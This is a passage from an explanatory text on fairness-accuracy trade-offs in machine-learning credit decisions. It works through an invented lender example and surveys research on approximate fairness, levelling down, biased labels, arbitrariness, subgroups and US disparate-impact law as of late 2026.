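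### Approximate fairness

The impossibility theorems rule out exact equality, but many users would accept a small difference. *The Possibility of Fairness* (Bell, Bynum and colleagues, 2023) argues that allowing such a difference makes several criteria compatible in many practical cases.

They start with the two error rates and accuracy. If two groups have the same false negative rate (1 minus the true positive rate) and the same false positive rate, their accuracies differ by the base-rate difference, d, times the difference between those two rates. Now let each measure differ between groups by up to γ. The share of all possible pairs of error rates that can meet the three limits is

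4γ/d − 4γ²/d²,

as long as 2γ is no more than d. With the lender's d of 0.2 and a margin of 0.05, the share is 75%. This does not mean that 75% of models would pass, because the calculation gives every pair of error rates the same weight, including those of useless classifiers.

Precision is harder to include. Bell and colleagues used a computer search to count the combinations of precision and error rates that meet a given margin. With a margin of 5 percentage points, they found many when base rates differed by less than 20 points, and more when base rates were near 50% and when precision was high.

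They then looked at 16 prediction tasks from five real datasets, comparing groups by characteristics such as sex, race and parents' education. For each task they asked whether some set of k people would meet the limits on precision and both error rates. They found such a set for at least one value of k in 29 of the 32 combinations of task and characteristic.

| Task and groups | Base rates | Workable share of people selected |
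|---|---|---|
| Employment, by sex | 44%, 49% | All shares tested |
| Travel time to work, by race | 49% to 69% | 5% to 55% |
| Diabetes risk, by sex | 90%, 45% | 5% to 10% |
| German exam result, rural and urban | 27%, 9% | None |

The search could use each person's true outcome when choosing the set. Bell and colleagues explain that if a set meets the limits, some function selects those people, even if that function only looks up their row numbers. They leave open how to train a model to find such a set from ordinary features.

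Suppose the lender makes 200 loans, 120 in group 1 and 80 in group 0, and borrowers repay 70% of them in each group. The true positive rate is then 0.14 in both groups, and the false positive rates are 0.09 in group 1 and 0.04 in group 0. All three measures are within 5 points across the groups. But the lender's 200 highest-scoring applicants would repay 92% of their loans, so meeting the limits would mean passing over much safer borrowers. The false positive rate is also more than twice as high in group 1, which is easy to miss when small rates are compared in percentage points.

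To stay within the limits while keeping its true positive rates near 0.7, the lender would need much better predictions. With true positive rates of 0.66 and 0.71, it would need false positive rates of about 0.16 and 0.11, compared with 0.29 in both groups at λ = 0.067. Bell and colleagues have shown that in many realistic cases the theorems do not rule out approximate fairness, but a developer still has to find out whether the available data are good enough to achieve it.

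### Hedden's coins

Another response is that some of these criteria are not requirements of fairness. The philosopher Brian Hedden supports this in *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness* (2021) with an example in which nobody seems to be treated unfairly.

Suppose each person receives a coin at random and is then sent at random to one of two rooms. Each coin's label gives its true chance of landing heads, and the coins land exactly in proportion to their labels. An algorithm uses the label as its score and predicts heads if the score is above 0.5. It does not use the room, and no algorithm could predict better.

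| | Room A | Room B |
|---|---|---|
| Coins | 12 with a 0.75 chance, 8 with 0.125 | 10 with a 0.6 chance, 10 with 0.4 |
| Coins that land heads | 10 of 20 | 10 of 20 |
| Predicted heads | 12 of 20 | 10 of 20 |
| True positive rate | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| False positive rate | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| Precision | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| Error rate | 0.2 | 0.4 |

The base rates are equal, yet the algorithm fails demographic parity, equal opportunity, equalized odds and equal precision. Hedden concludes that ten of the 11 criteria he considers, all except calibration within groups, cannot be necessary for fairness, although violating one may still be evidence that something is wrong. The measures differ between the rooms because room A has more coins that are easy to predict. The lender's groups differ similarly because only group 1 has applicants who are almost certain to repay.

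Eleonora Viganò and three colleagues object that real predictions about people work differently. They argue that a coin's label describes that coin alone, whereas machine learning predictions about a person rely on data about other people. Hertweck (2023), a member of that team, explains in a summary, *People are not coins*, that the criteria might still be necessary for predictions of this second kind. Hedden partly answers this objection in his paper, where he also imagines taking any perfectly calibrated algorithm, such as one that predicts loan defaults, and sending the people it scores to two rooms at random. The statistics can still differ between the rooms, and it is hard to see how that could make the algorithm unfair to the people in one of them.

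A stronger objection is that rooms are not like races or sexes. A room has no history of oppression and does not affect anyone's coin, as Hedden acknowledges. A single counterexample shows that a criterion is not necessary in every possible case, but the criterion may still be necessary for groups whose histories helped produce the differences in the data.

Equalized odds could also be defended in a revised form that compares people by their chances instead of their outcomes. If a "heads person" is someone whose coin favours heads, the algorithm classifies everyone correctly in both rooms. The lender's original threshold of 0.5 would then satisfy the revised criterion, because it approves everyone who is more likely than not to repay, and turning the control towards demographic parity would violate it.

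Calibration has critics too. In *Post Hoc Interventions and Machine Bias*, Lippert-Rasmussen points out that we do not consider a lack of calibration in ordinary hiring to be unfair bias, and sees little reason to treat algorithms differently. A score can also be calibrated for women and for immigrants but not for immigrant women. In *New Possibilities for Fair Algorithms*, Nielsen and Stewart (2024) propose a weaker criterion, Spanning, which every calibrated score satisfies. Unlike calibration, Spanning can be satisfied along with equalized odds in non-trivial cases.

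Hedden's argument does not rule out fairness controls, because it concerns whether predictions are fair, and he treats decisions as a separate matter. One remedy he suggests for unjust results is to leave the predictions alone and use different thresholds for different groups, which is what the lender's control does.

### When the recorded base rates are wrong

All these limits depend on the base rates, which a lender knows only from its records. In *On the (im)possibility of fairness*, Friedler, Scheidegger and Venkatasubramanian (2016) distinguish the qualities a decision-maker cares about, such as reliability as a borrower, from the data used as proxies for them. They describe two opposing assumptions about how the data relate to those qualities.

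"What you see is what you get" assumes that the data reflect the real qualities with little distortion. "We're all equal" assumes that the groups do not really differ in the relevant quality. *Towards Equalised Odds as Fairness Metric in Academic Performance Prediction* (2022) notes that these assumptions contradict each other if the data show a difference between groups. The data cannot show which assumption is right, because the accuracy of the data is in dispute.

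Whether accuracy is measured against recorded or true repayment can change which classifier looks more accurate. Suppose 60% of each group really repay, but the records wrongly list a third of group 0's repayments as defaults. The recorded base rates are then 0.4 in group 0 and 0.6 in group 1. A classifier that identified every true repayer would approve 60% of each group. Measured against the records, it would make 200 errors among group 0's 1,000 applicants, exactly the minimum that Zhao and Gordon's bound requires for demographic parity. A classifier that matched the records perfectly would have a 0.20 gap in approval rates and refuse 200 applicants who would have repaid.

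Blum and Stangl (2019), in *Recovering from Biased Data*, studied training data that misrepresent one group, either because some of its members are missing or because its labels are wrong. They proved that, under certain conditions, training on such data with an equal opportunity constraint produces the most accurate classifier for the true population.

For example, two groups of applicants each contain 500 people with strong finances, who have an 80% chance of repaying, and 500 with weak finances, who have a 20% chance. The groups are identical, but the records list a random half of group 0's repayments as defaults. Strong applicants in group 0 therefore appear to repay only 40% of the time, and an ordinary classifier refuses everyone in that group.

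A random half of the repayments were lost, so the recorded true positive rate is still correct. In group 1, approving the strong applicants gives a true positive rate of 0.8. To match that rate in group 0 with the fewest recorded errors, the classifier has to approve the strong applicants there too.

| Training | Accuracy on the records | True accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No constraint | 77.5% | 65% |
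| Equal opportunity | 72.5% | 80% |

A developer who looked only at the records would think fairness had reduced accuracy by 5 percentage points, when it had really raised accuracy by 15.

The result depends on how the errors arise and on the properties of the most accurate classifier. If the missing repayments were mostly from applicants with strong finances, the recorded true positive rate would be misleading too. *How Far Can Fairness Constraints Help Recover From Biased Data?* (Mohit Sharma, 2023) extends the proof to any population and any type of classifier, as long as the most accurate classifier is fair and robust and the bias meets certain conditions. The lender in the main example fails the fairness requirement. Its scores are the true probabilities, and its most accurate classifier has true positive rates of 0.78 and 0.61, so imposing equal opportunity reduces its true accuracy.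 Before claiming that a control corrects bias in the data, a developer needs evidence about the bias from outside the training records, such as an audit of unrecorded repayments.

### When only approved applicants have outcomes

Even accurate records lack outcomes for the people a lender refused, which statisticians call the selective labels problem. At the common threshold, the lender approves 1,000 people, of whom about 712 repay. Because it doesn't know whether the other 1,000 would have repaid, it can conclude only that its accuracy is between 36% and 86%, unless it trusts its scores. It can still calculate each group's precision, which depends only on the people it approved.

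Liu, Molinari and Velez (2026), in *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels*, work out what a decision-maker can learn about the fairness-accuracy frontier. They measure accuracy separately for each group, so their frontier balances three quantities instead of two: the accuracy in each of the two groups and the disparity.

Liu and colleagues first assume nothing about how the missing outcomes differ from the known ones. With demographic parity as the fairness measure, they give a test of whether at least one possible set of missing outcomes would put the current algorithm on the frontier. If none would, they construct a single alternative that improves accuracy in both groups without increasing disparity, whatever the missing outcomes are.

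Such a conclusion is possible because some mistakes involve only people with known outcomes. Suppose a proposed rule would refuse a type of group 1 applicant that has usually repaid past loans and approve another type in the group that has usually defaulted. Approving the first type instead of the second, in equal numbers, would improve accuracy in group 1 without changing the approval rates. The same swap in group 0 would improve accuracy there too.

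Liu and colleagues need stronger assumptions to estimate a single frontier. Among people with the same recorded characteristics, those with known outcomes must be as likely to repay as the rest. Everyone must also have had some chance of approval. The estimate can then give more weight to types of people who rarely got loans. Liu and colleagues were still preparing applications to real data in October 2026.

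A lender with a strict threshold fails the second assumption, because nobody below 0.5 gets a loan. It could fix this by lending to a random 5% of the applicants it would otherwise refuse and counting each of them 20 times. In the example, that means 50 extra loans, of which about 14 would be repaid and 36 would not. The results would give the lender a rough estimate of how many good borrowers it refuses, but 50 loans are too few to compare the two groups precisely.

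## Who gains, who loses and how a setting can be justified

Closing the lender's gap changes 250 decisions. Raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.6 for group 1 denies loans to 125 people who would otherwise have received them, all with scores between 0.5 and 0.6, while lowering it from 0.5 to 0.4 for group 0 gives loans to 125 people with scores between 0.4 and 0.5.

| People whose decision changes | Would repay | Would default |
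|---|---|---|
| Group 1, newly refused | 68.75 | 56.25 |
| Group 0, newly approved | 56.25 | 68.75 |

About 69 people in group 1 lose a loan they would have repaid, and about 69 people in group 0 get one they will default on. The move makes 137.5 new mistakes and corrects 112.5 old ones, so accuracy falls by only 25 decisions in 2,000. Accuracy reflects only this net change, but the new mistakes and the corrections affect different people.

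Very different policies can also produce the same gap and the same accuracy. The lender could reach parity by moving only one of the thresholds.

| Thresholds (group 1, group 0) | Approved in each group | Total loans | Defaults | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6, 0.4 | 500 | 1,000 | 300 | 70.00% |
| 0.7, 0.5 | 375 | 750 | 187.5 | 68.75% |
| 0.5, 0.3 | 625 | 1,250 | 437.5 | 68.75% |

The second and third policies, in the last two rows, have the same accuracy and a gap of zero. The second refuses 250 more people in group 1 without giving anyone in group 0 a loan, while the third approves 250 more people in group 0 and refuses nobody new.

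### Levelling down

Levelling down means closing a gap by serving the better-off group worse, without benefiting the other group. Raising group 1's threshold to 0.7 does exactly this.

The thresholds 0.6 and 0.4 are harder to classify because their effect depends on the lender's budget. If the lender has money for only 1,000 loans, each refusal in group 1 frees money for a loan in group 0. If it has money for more, the 125 people in group 0 could have had their loans without the 125 refusals in group 1, which only make two percentages match. A program that maximises accuracy at a given gap makes those refusals whatever the budget, because closing the gap from both sides adds 25 errors and closing it from one side adds 50.

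In some systems, narrowing the gap between groups leaves every group worse off. *Leveling Down in Computer Vision* (Zietlow, Lohaus and colleagues, 2022) tested fairness methods on the CelebA photographs, with men and women as the groups, and averaged the results over 13 labels such as "smiling" and "eyeglasses". One method penalized a smooth version of the gap in true positive rates.

| Measure | No penalty | With penalty |
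|---|---|---|
| Gap in true positive rates | 12.5 points | 3.8 points |
| True positive rate, better-served group | 73.9% | 56.1% |
| True positive rate, worse-served group | 61.3% | 52.3% |
| Accuracy, worse-served group | 90.1% | 87.9% |

The penalty removed 70% of the unfairness, as measured by the gap. But the network now missed almost half of the true cases in the group the penalty was meant to help.

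Zietlow and colleagues attribute the problem to the ability of large networks to fit their training images almost perfectly. A network that makes hardly any errors on those images has hardly any gap in error rates for the penalty to correct. The gap on new images comes from differences in how well the network generalises to each group, which the penalty does not measure. The penalty can still narrow that gap by making the network less accurate, since random or constant predictions have no gap.

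Two other methods did not follow this pattern. Reweighting the examples raised the worse-served group's true positive rate from 57.1% to 59.7%, and domain-independent training raised it to 66.1%. Both lowered that group's accuracy by about half a percentage point.

Zietlow and colleagues propose generating synthetic training images for whichever group the network currently performs worst on, as measured on images held out from training. With four groups, defined by sex and by whether the person has the attribute being classified, this raised the worst group's accuracy from 61.7% to 68.1%. The gap in true positive rates between the sexes fell from 22.0 to 12.3 percentage points, and overall accuracy fell from 87.4% to 85.8%. With only two groups, the worst group's accuracy rose by just 0.2 points and the gap between the sexes grew. They advise judging a model by its error rate in the group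 it performs worst on, and collecting more data from that group.

### Is equality worth having when nobody gains?

Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023), in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*, argue that developers can rarely justify levelling down. Their main example is an imaginary system that predicts lung cancer and misses more future cases among Black patients than among white patients. Its developers can flag more Black patients as high-risk, which catches more cancers but also causes more false alarms. At some point the false alarms do too much harm, and a gap in detection rates may remain. The developers could close it by levelling down, which here means flagging fewer white patients, but then more white patients would have undetected cancer and no Black patient would be better off.

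They also object to the message that levelling down can convey. After a court ordered Jackson, Mississippi, to desegregate its public swimming pools, the city closed them all, and the US Supreme Court upheld the closure in 1971. The closure left Black and white residents with the same access to the pools, but it also showed that the city would give up a benefit to avoid sharing it.

Ordinary fairness software produces levelling down too. Mittelstadt and colleagues ran the example from Fairlearn's quick-start guide with deeper decision trees and used the reductions approach to equalise approval rates, true positive rates and true negative rates in turn. Each time, the rate rose in the worse-off group and fell in the better-off one. They add that such falls are not visible in standard reports, which give only the difference between the groups.

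Egalitarians have replies, and Mittelstadt and colleagues set out several of them. A strict egalitarian values equality for its own sake, and so considers a more equal outcome better in one respect even if it benefits nobody. Most egalitarians are pluralists who also value welfare, so they can agree that matching detection rates has some value and still think the missed cancers outweigh it.

A more practical reply is that equality can have good effects later or elsewhere. A college that has always spent heavily on men's sport may be unable to spend as much on women's, so equal funding requires cutting the men's budget. Levelling down can also be a form of pressure. Benton County, Oregon, once stopped issuing marriage licences to anyone until the state settled whether same-sex couples could marry. Similarly, a developer could limit a model's performance for the largest group of customers until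 the company made the model work for everyone.

Mittelstadt and colleagues accept that such reasons can succeed, but only if developers state their aim and give evidence about the setting, which they seldom do. Their case is strongest in medicine, where diagnosing one patient correctly takes nothing away from another. It is less clear in credit, because if the two groups borrow to bid for the same houses, a loan to one applicant can make another worse off. Refusals in group 1 might then help people in group 0 even if the lender has plenty of money.

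### A minimum rate as the control

Mittelstadt and colleagues instead recommend a minimum rate constraint. The user sets the lowest acceptable approval rate, true positive rate or precision for any group, and the program maximises accuracy subject to that minimum. The minimum is still a single control parameter, but lowering the better-off group's rate does not help to meet it.

For the lender, a minimum approval rate of 50% moves only group 0's threshold.

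| Rule | Thresholds (group 1, group 0) | Approved (group 1, group 0) | Gap | Accuracy | Newly refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gap of zero | 0.60, 0.40 | 500, 500 | 0 | 70.00% | 125 |
| Gap of at most 0.125 | 0.55, 0.45 | 562.5, 437.5 | 0.125 | 70.94% | 62.5 |
| Minimum rate of 50% | 0.50, 0.40 | 625, 500 | 0.125 | 70.63% | 0 |

The minimum rate gives group 0 as many loans as full parity does, with half the extra errors and no new refusals. But the lender makes 1,125 loans instead of 1,000, and defaults rise from about 288 to 356. The lender and the new borrowers who default bear the loss, instead of refused applicants.

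On the Adult census data, Mittelstadt and colleagues found that raising the minimum approval rate first lifted women's rate until it matched men's, and then lifted both together. Narrowing the gap to a given size with a minimum rate usually reduces accuracy more than limiting the gap directly, because a minimum rate rules out refusing more people in the better-off group, which would lose less accuracy. A user who keeps raising the minimum will eventually approve everybody, so the control needs an upper limit.

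### When the best rule prefers lower scores

With demographic parity, the lender always approves the highest scorers within each group, but some other fairness measures can reverse that order. In *Fairness vs Performance*, Wilms and Heitz (2026) studied measures that compare the average benefit each group gets from the decisions. They proved that the best trade-offs always use one threshold per group, whatever kind of algorithm produces them. But the positive decision can go to people who score below the threshold instead of those above it.

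Parity can require making one group worse off when the fairness measure counts some positive decisions as harmful. Suppose a repaid loan is worth +1 to the borrower and a default −1, and fairness means an equal average benefit per applicant in each group. A loan to someone who repays with probability p then has an expected benefit of 2p − 1. Group 0 does best with a threshold of p = 0.5, which gives it an average benefit of 0.11 per applicant. The same threshold gives group 1 an average of 0.31. Because group 0 cannot exceed 0.11, the two averages can be equal only if group 1 is made worse off.

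Suppose also that the lender earns 1 unit from a repaid loan and loses half a unit on a default, as the decision-maker does in Wilms and Heitz's example. Two rules for group 1 lower that group's average benefit to 0.11.

| Rule for group 1 | Approved of 1,000 | Lender's profit in units |
|---|---|---|
| Approve scores above 0.90 | 125 | 116 |
| Approve scores below 0.92 | 905 | 311 |

The second rule refuses the 95 safest borrowers and lends to everyone else, including people with a 20% chance of repaying. The harm to bad borrowers cancels out the benefit to good ones. The lender profits from both rules, but much more from the second. Rules that equalise precision can also set a ceiling like this, above which the safest borrowers are refused.

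Wilms and Heitz show that under demographic parity the chance of approval cannot fall as the score rises within a group, because every approval counts as equally beneficial. A developer using a measure of benefit or precision should check that this still holds.

### The same figures, different people

Two models can have the same gap and accuracy but refuse different applicants. In the earlier example of tied scores, the lender had to refuse 75 of the 125 people in group 1 who scored 0.55, and chose them at random. If it drew again, it would still refuse 75 people, but on average only 45 of them would be people it refused the first time.

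Long, Hsu and colleagues (2023) found in *Arbitrariness Lies Beyond the Fairness-Accuracy Frontier* that fairness methods can make similarly trained models disagree more about individuals. They trained ten models on Brazilian exam records, changing only the random seed, and applied several fairness methods to each. The average of the racial gaps in true and false positive rates fell from 0.28 to 0.04, while accuracy fell only from 67% to 66%. With two methods, scores became more consistent for about half the students but varied much more from seed to seed for the rest. In another student dataset, the decision for about 20% of students was close to a coin flip.

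Adding a fairness limit can leave more room for disagreement over individual decisions. Long and colleagues illustrate this with a classifier that applies one threshold to everyone. Without the limit, a single threshold gives the fewest errors. A limit on the gap can rule out that threshold and leave two equally accurate replacements, one on each side of it. People who score between the two get a loan under one and are refused under the other, and neither the gap nor the accuracy gives a reason to prefer either threshold.

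Long and colleagues reduce the variation by averaging the scores of many models. With 30 models on the exam records and 17 on the other dataset, the variation returned to its level before the fairness method was applied. The averaged models stayed fair in these experiments, but Long and colleagues have no proof that they always will.

Krco, Laugel and colleagues (2023), in *When mitigating bias is unfair*, compared different methods tuned to similar fairness and accuracy on five datasets. Of all the people whose decision changed under at least one method, fewer than 9% had it changed by every method. That figure tends to shrink as more methods are compared. Results from repeating one method ten times are more useful to a developer, and the table gives some for demographic parity. Each cell shows the average share of people whose decision changed in a run, followed by the share whose decision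 changed in all ten runs.

| Method | Adult | COMPAS |
|---|---|---|
| Group thresholds | 8.6%, 8.5% | 16.0%, 13.5% |
| Adversarial training | 11.6%, 4.2% | 16.5%, 1.5% |
| Reductions approach | 18.9%, 0.06% | 31.1%, 29.7% |

Group thresholds affected nearly the same people every time. On the Adult data, almost nobody was consistently affected by the reductions approach, probably in part because that approach draws a classifier at random for each decision. This difference gives a lender that has to explain refusals a further reason to prefer thresholds.

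Disagreement can be smaller than this. *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* (2026) examines a pool of models with similar accuracy and similarly low disparities in error rates. Two models from the pool gave the same prediction for a person 91% of the time, and nearly 70% of people got the same prediction from every model. The disagreements mostly concerned people close to the decision boundary. The models may have been more alike because they all had to satisfy monotonicity constraints, which stop a prediction from moving the wrong way as a risk factor increases.

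### Subgroups

A control that compares two groups can leave large differences inside them. Suppose each of the lender's groups has 500 men and 500 women.

| | Men approved | Women approved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | 400 | 100 | 500 |
| Group 0 | 100 | 400 | 500 |
| Total | 500 | 500 | 1,000 |

The lender approves 80% of the men in group 1 and only 20% of the women in that group, even though the gap between the groups and the gap between men and women are both zero. Michael Kearns and colleagues called this "fairness gerrymandering" in 2017 and proposed training against an auditor that searches for the subgroup with the worst disparity, giving larger subgroups more weight.

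A subgroup can lose even when its group gains. If the lender retrains its model to close the gap, approvals in group 0 might rise from 375 to 500 while approvals of its older members fall from 175 to 150. Krco and colleagues cite research in which correcting a gender bias can fail to benefit older people. With group thresholds on fixed scores, lowering group 0's threshold can only add approvals there, so none of its subgroups can lose approvals, but subgroups of group 1 have no such protection.

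Checking every subgroup becomes impossible as the number of characteristics grows. Ten yes-or-no characteristics make 1,024 combinations, so a lender with 2,000 applicants would have an average of about two people in each. Someone has to choose a shorter list in advance, starting with subgroups that have historically been excluded and have enough members to measure.

### What happens after the loan

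An approval helps a borrower only if the loan works out. Liu, Dean and colleagues (2018), in *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning*, modelled how one round of lending changes a group's average credit rating. A repaid loan raises the borrower's rating, a default lowers it, and a refusal leaves it unchanged. For someone whose chance of repaying is p, a loan has an expected effect of

gain × p − loss × (1 − p).

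The average change is this amount summed over everyone approved and divided by the size of the group. The table shows the model's results for group 0 with three invented pairs of gains and losses.

| Points gained by repaying, lost by defaulting | Threshold 0.5 (37.5% approved) | Threshold 0.4 (50% approved) | Threshold 0.3 (62.5% approved) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30, 20 | +4.7 | +5.0 | +4.7 |
| 25, 25 | +2.8 | +2.5 | +1.6 |
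| 20, 30 | +0.9 | 0 | −1.6 |

In the top row, a loan helps anyone with more than a 40% chance of repaying, so moving to parity at 0.4 benefits the group. In the middle row, parity still raises the average rating, but by less than the original rule did, which Liu and colleagues call relative harm. In the bottom row, parity cancels the improvement, and the even lower threshold of 0.3 lowers the average rating below its starting point, which they call active harm.

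Lenders usually lose more from a default than they earn from a repayment, so Liu and colleagues assume that a loan needs a higher chance of repayment to be worthwhile for the lender than for the borrower. They prove that, under this assumption, a lender maximising profit never lowers a group's average rating. The bottom row breaks the assumption because the borrower needs a 60% chance of repayment and the lender only 50%. Even when the assumption holds, demographic parity and equal opportunity can each lower a group's average rating.

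Small groups face the greatest risk because the most accurate or profitable way to close a gap is to move their threshold furthest. When group 0 had only 200 of the 2,000 applicants, imposing parity lowered its threshold to 0.32. Using the figures in the bottom row, the group's average rating would fall by 1.2 points.

Neither demographic parity nor equal opportunity is always better for the disadvantaged group. Under demographic parity, a lender never lends less to that group than it would if it maximised profit. Under equal opportunity, it can lend less if the group already has the higher true positive rate, but in other cases its more cautious lending prevents harm that demographic parity would cause. If the lender underestimates the group's chances of repaying, it lends too little to begin with, so extra loans are more likely to help.

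Liu and colleagues suggest controlling the outcome directly. The lender decides how much profit it will give up, then raises the group's approval rate until the average rating stops improving or it has given up that amount. The control parameter is then a sum of money. This method requires a reliable model of how loans affect borrowers, and an average can still hide individual losses. In the middle row, for example, moving to parity adds 25 points for each of the 56 new borrowers who repay and takes 25 from each of the 69 who default.

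### Choosing and defending a setting

A developer can measure what each setting does but has no special authority to decide who should lose out. The people responsible for the lending policy should decide that, within legal limits and after hearing from applicants in both groups. They need to know how each option affects applicants so that they can debate it. For the lender, narrowing the gap by one percentage point moves five loans from group 1 to group 0. At the start of the scale, all ten people affected have about an even chance of repaying. Near parity, the five who lose loans have a 60% chance of repaying, and the five who gain them have a 40% chance.

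Krco and colleagues propose five questions to ask about any change of this kind. The lender's move to parity gives these answers.

| Question | Answer for the lender |
|---|---|
| How many decisions change? | 250 of 2,000 |
| In which direction? | 125 approvals become refusals and 125 refusals become approvals |
| What happens to approval rates? | 50% overall before and after; 62.5% becomes 50% in group 1, and 37.5% becomes 50% in group 0 |
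| Who is affected? | People in group 1 scoring 0.5 to 0.6 and people in group 0 scoring 0.4 to 0.5 |
| Where does unfairness remain? | Unknown until the lender checks subgroups |

Good reasons for a setting are facts about the applicants and the lender's data. The lender might have an audit showing that its data understate how often group 0 repays, or evidence that borrowers just below the old threshold benefited from their loans. It might have found that the refused applicants in group 1 can easily borrow elsewhere. A software default is a poor reason. So is a bend in the fairness-accuracy curve, because the curve's shape does not measure how much a refusal harms an applicant.

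The people responsible should choose the disparity measure and test data before they see the results. *Same Model, Different People* (2026) cites an analysis in which different design and evaluation choices gave one model very different fairness scores, which would let someone pick a flattering score. A written decision should also include a date or an event, such as a change in the applicants, that triggers a review.

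### Less discriminatory alternatives and the Upstart case

American law distinguishes two kinds of discrimination. Disparate treatment means treating someone differently because of a protected characteristic such as race. Disparate impact means using a neutral-looking policy that harms one group more than others without adequate justification. In a typical disparate-impact case, the claimant first shows the disparity, and the company then shows that the policy serves a legitimate business need. The claimant can still win by identifying a less discriminatory alternative, a policy that meets the need with a smaller disparity.

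Wilms and Heitz describe a legal obligation to search for such alternatives. In court, the claimant usually has to produce one, but a lender that has never looked will find it hard to argue that none exists. A search is worthwhile because many models can be about equally accurate. *Selecting for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2025) starts from this multiplicity, so the variation that makes individual decisions arbitrary also gives a lender room to choose a fairer model.

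The best-documented search concerns Upstart, an American company that uses machine learning to assess personal loan applicants for banks. In 2020 a campaign group, the Student Borrower Protection Center, reported that a hypothetical graduate of Howard University, a historically Black institution, would pay more for an Upstart loan than an otherwise identical graduate of New York University. Upstart then agreed with the group and the NAACP Legal Defense Fund to have the civil rights law firm Relman Colfax independently monitor its lending.

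The monitor published four reports between April 2021 and March 2024. It found substantially lower approval rates for Black applicants than for white ones and looked for alternative models that would narrow the difference. In the end, the monitor and Upstart could not agree on whether the company should adopt a less discriminatory model. They disagreed mainly about how much predictive performance an alternative could lose and still meet the company's needs.

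For the invented lender, cutting the gap from 0.25 to 0.10 changes 150 decisions and adds nine errors among 2,000 applicants. In a test of that size, chance alone could move the difference by about 24 errors either way, so the test could not show that the fairer rule was less accurate. A supporter of the change can reasonably argue that a loss too small to detect is no reason to keep the larger gap. An opponent can reply that the expected loss is real and would mean 4,500 extra errors among a million applicants. More data can narrow the uncertainty, but the parties still have to agree on how large a loss is acceptable. A lender can avoid part of this dispute by writing down that limit before searching for a setting.

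### American law in late 2026

Federal agencies have largely withdrawn from disparate-impact enforcement. An executive order of April 2025 directed them to give such cases low priority, and in December 2025 the Justice Department repealed its disparate-impact rules for organisations that receive federal money. In November 2025 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which writes the rules under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, proposed stating that the Act does not cover disparate impact. The Act does not explicitly mention disparate impact, and the Supreme Court has never decided whether the Act covers it. A lender choosing a setting should check which wording of the Bureau's Regulation B is in force.

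An executive order cannot repeal a statute. Congress wrote disparate impact into employment law in 1991, and the Supreme Court held in 2015 that the Fair Housing Act, which applies to mortgages, also covers it. Private claimants can still sue under both laws, and states can enforce their own. In July 2025 the student lender Earnest agreed to pay Massachusetts $2.5 million to settle allegations, including that it failed to test its automated lending models for disparate impact.

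Explicit group thresholds carry a different and more immediate risk because they are a form of disparate treatment. Since 1991, federal law has forbidden employers to use different cutoff scores on employment tests because of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act forbids discrimination against applicants, so an American lender that sets separate thresholds by race or sex should not expect its aim of reducing disparity to excuse them. The Act allows special credit programmes for disadvantaged groups under some conditions, but the Bureau's 2025 proposal would stop commercial lenders from using race or sex to decide who qualifies.

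American lenders therefore have a legal reason to prefer controls that use group membership only in training, even where thresholds would be more accurate. It is uncertain how much protection this gives them. Wilms and Heitz examined such a model on the Adult census data. It had no access to group membership when making decisions, yet at a gap of 0.05 it behaved as if it applied a lower threshold to one group and a higher one to the other, because other features indicated group membership. Wilms and Heitz ask whether a court that considers explicit group thresholds discriminatory should treat a model that has learned to imitate them any differently.
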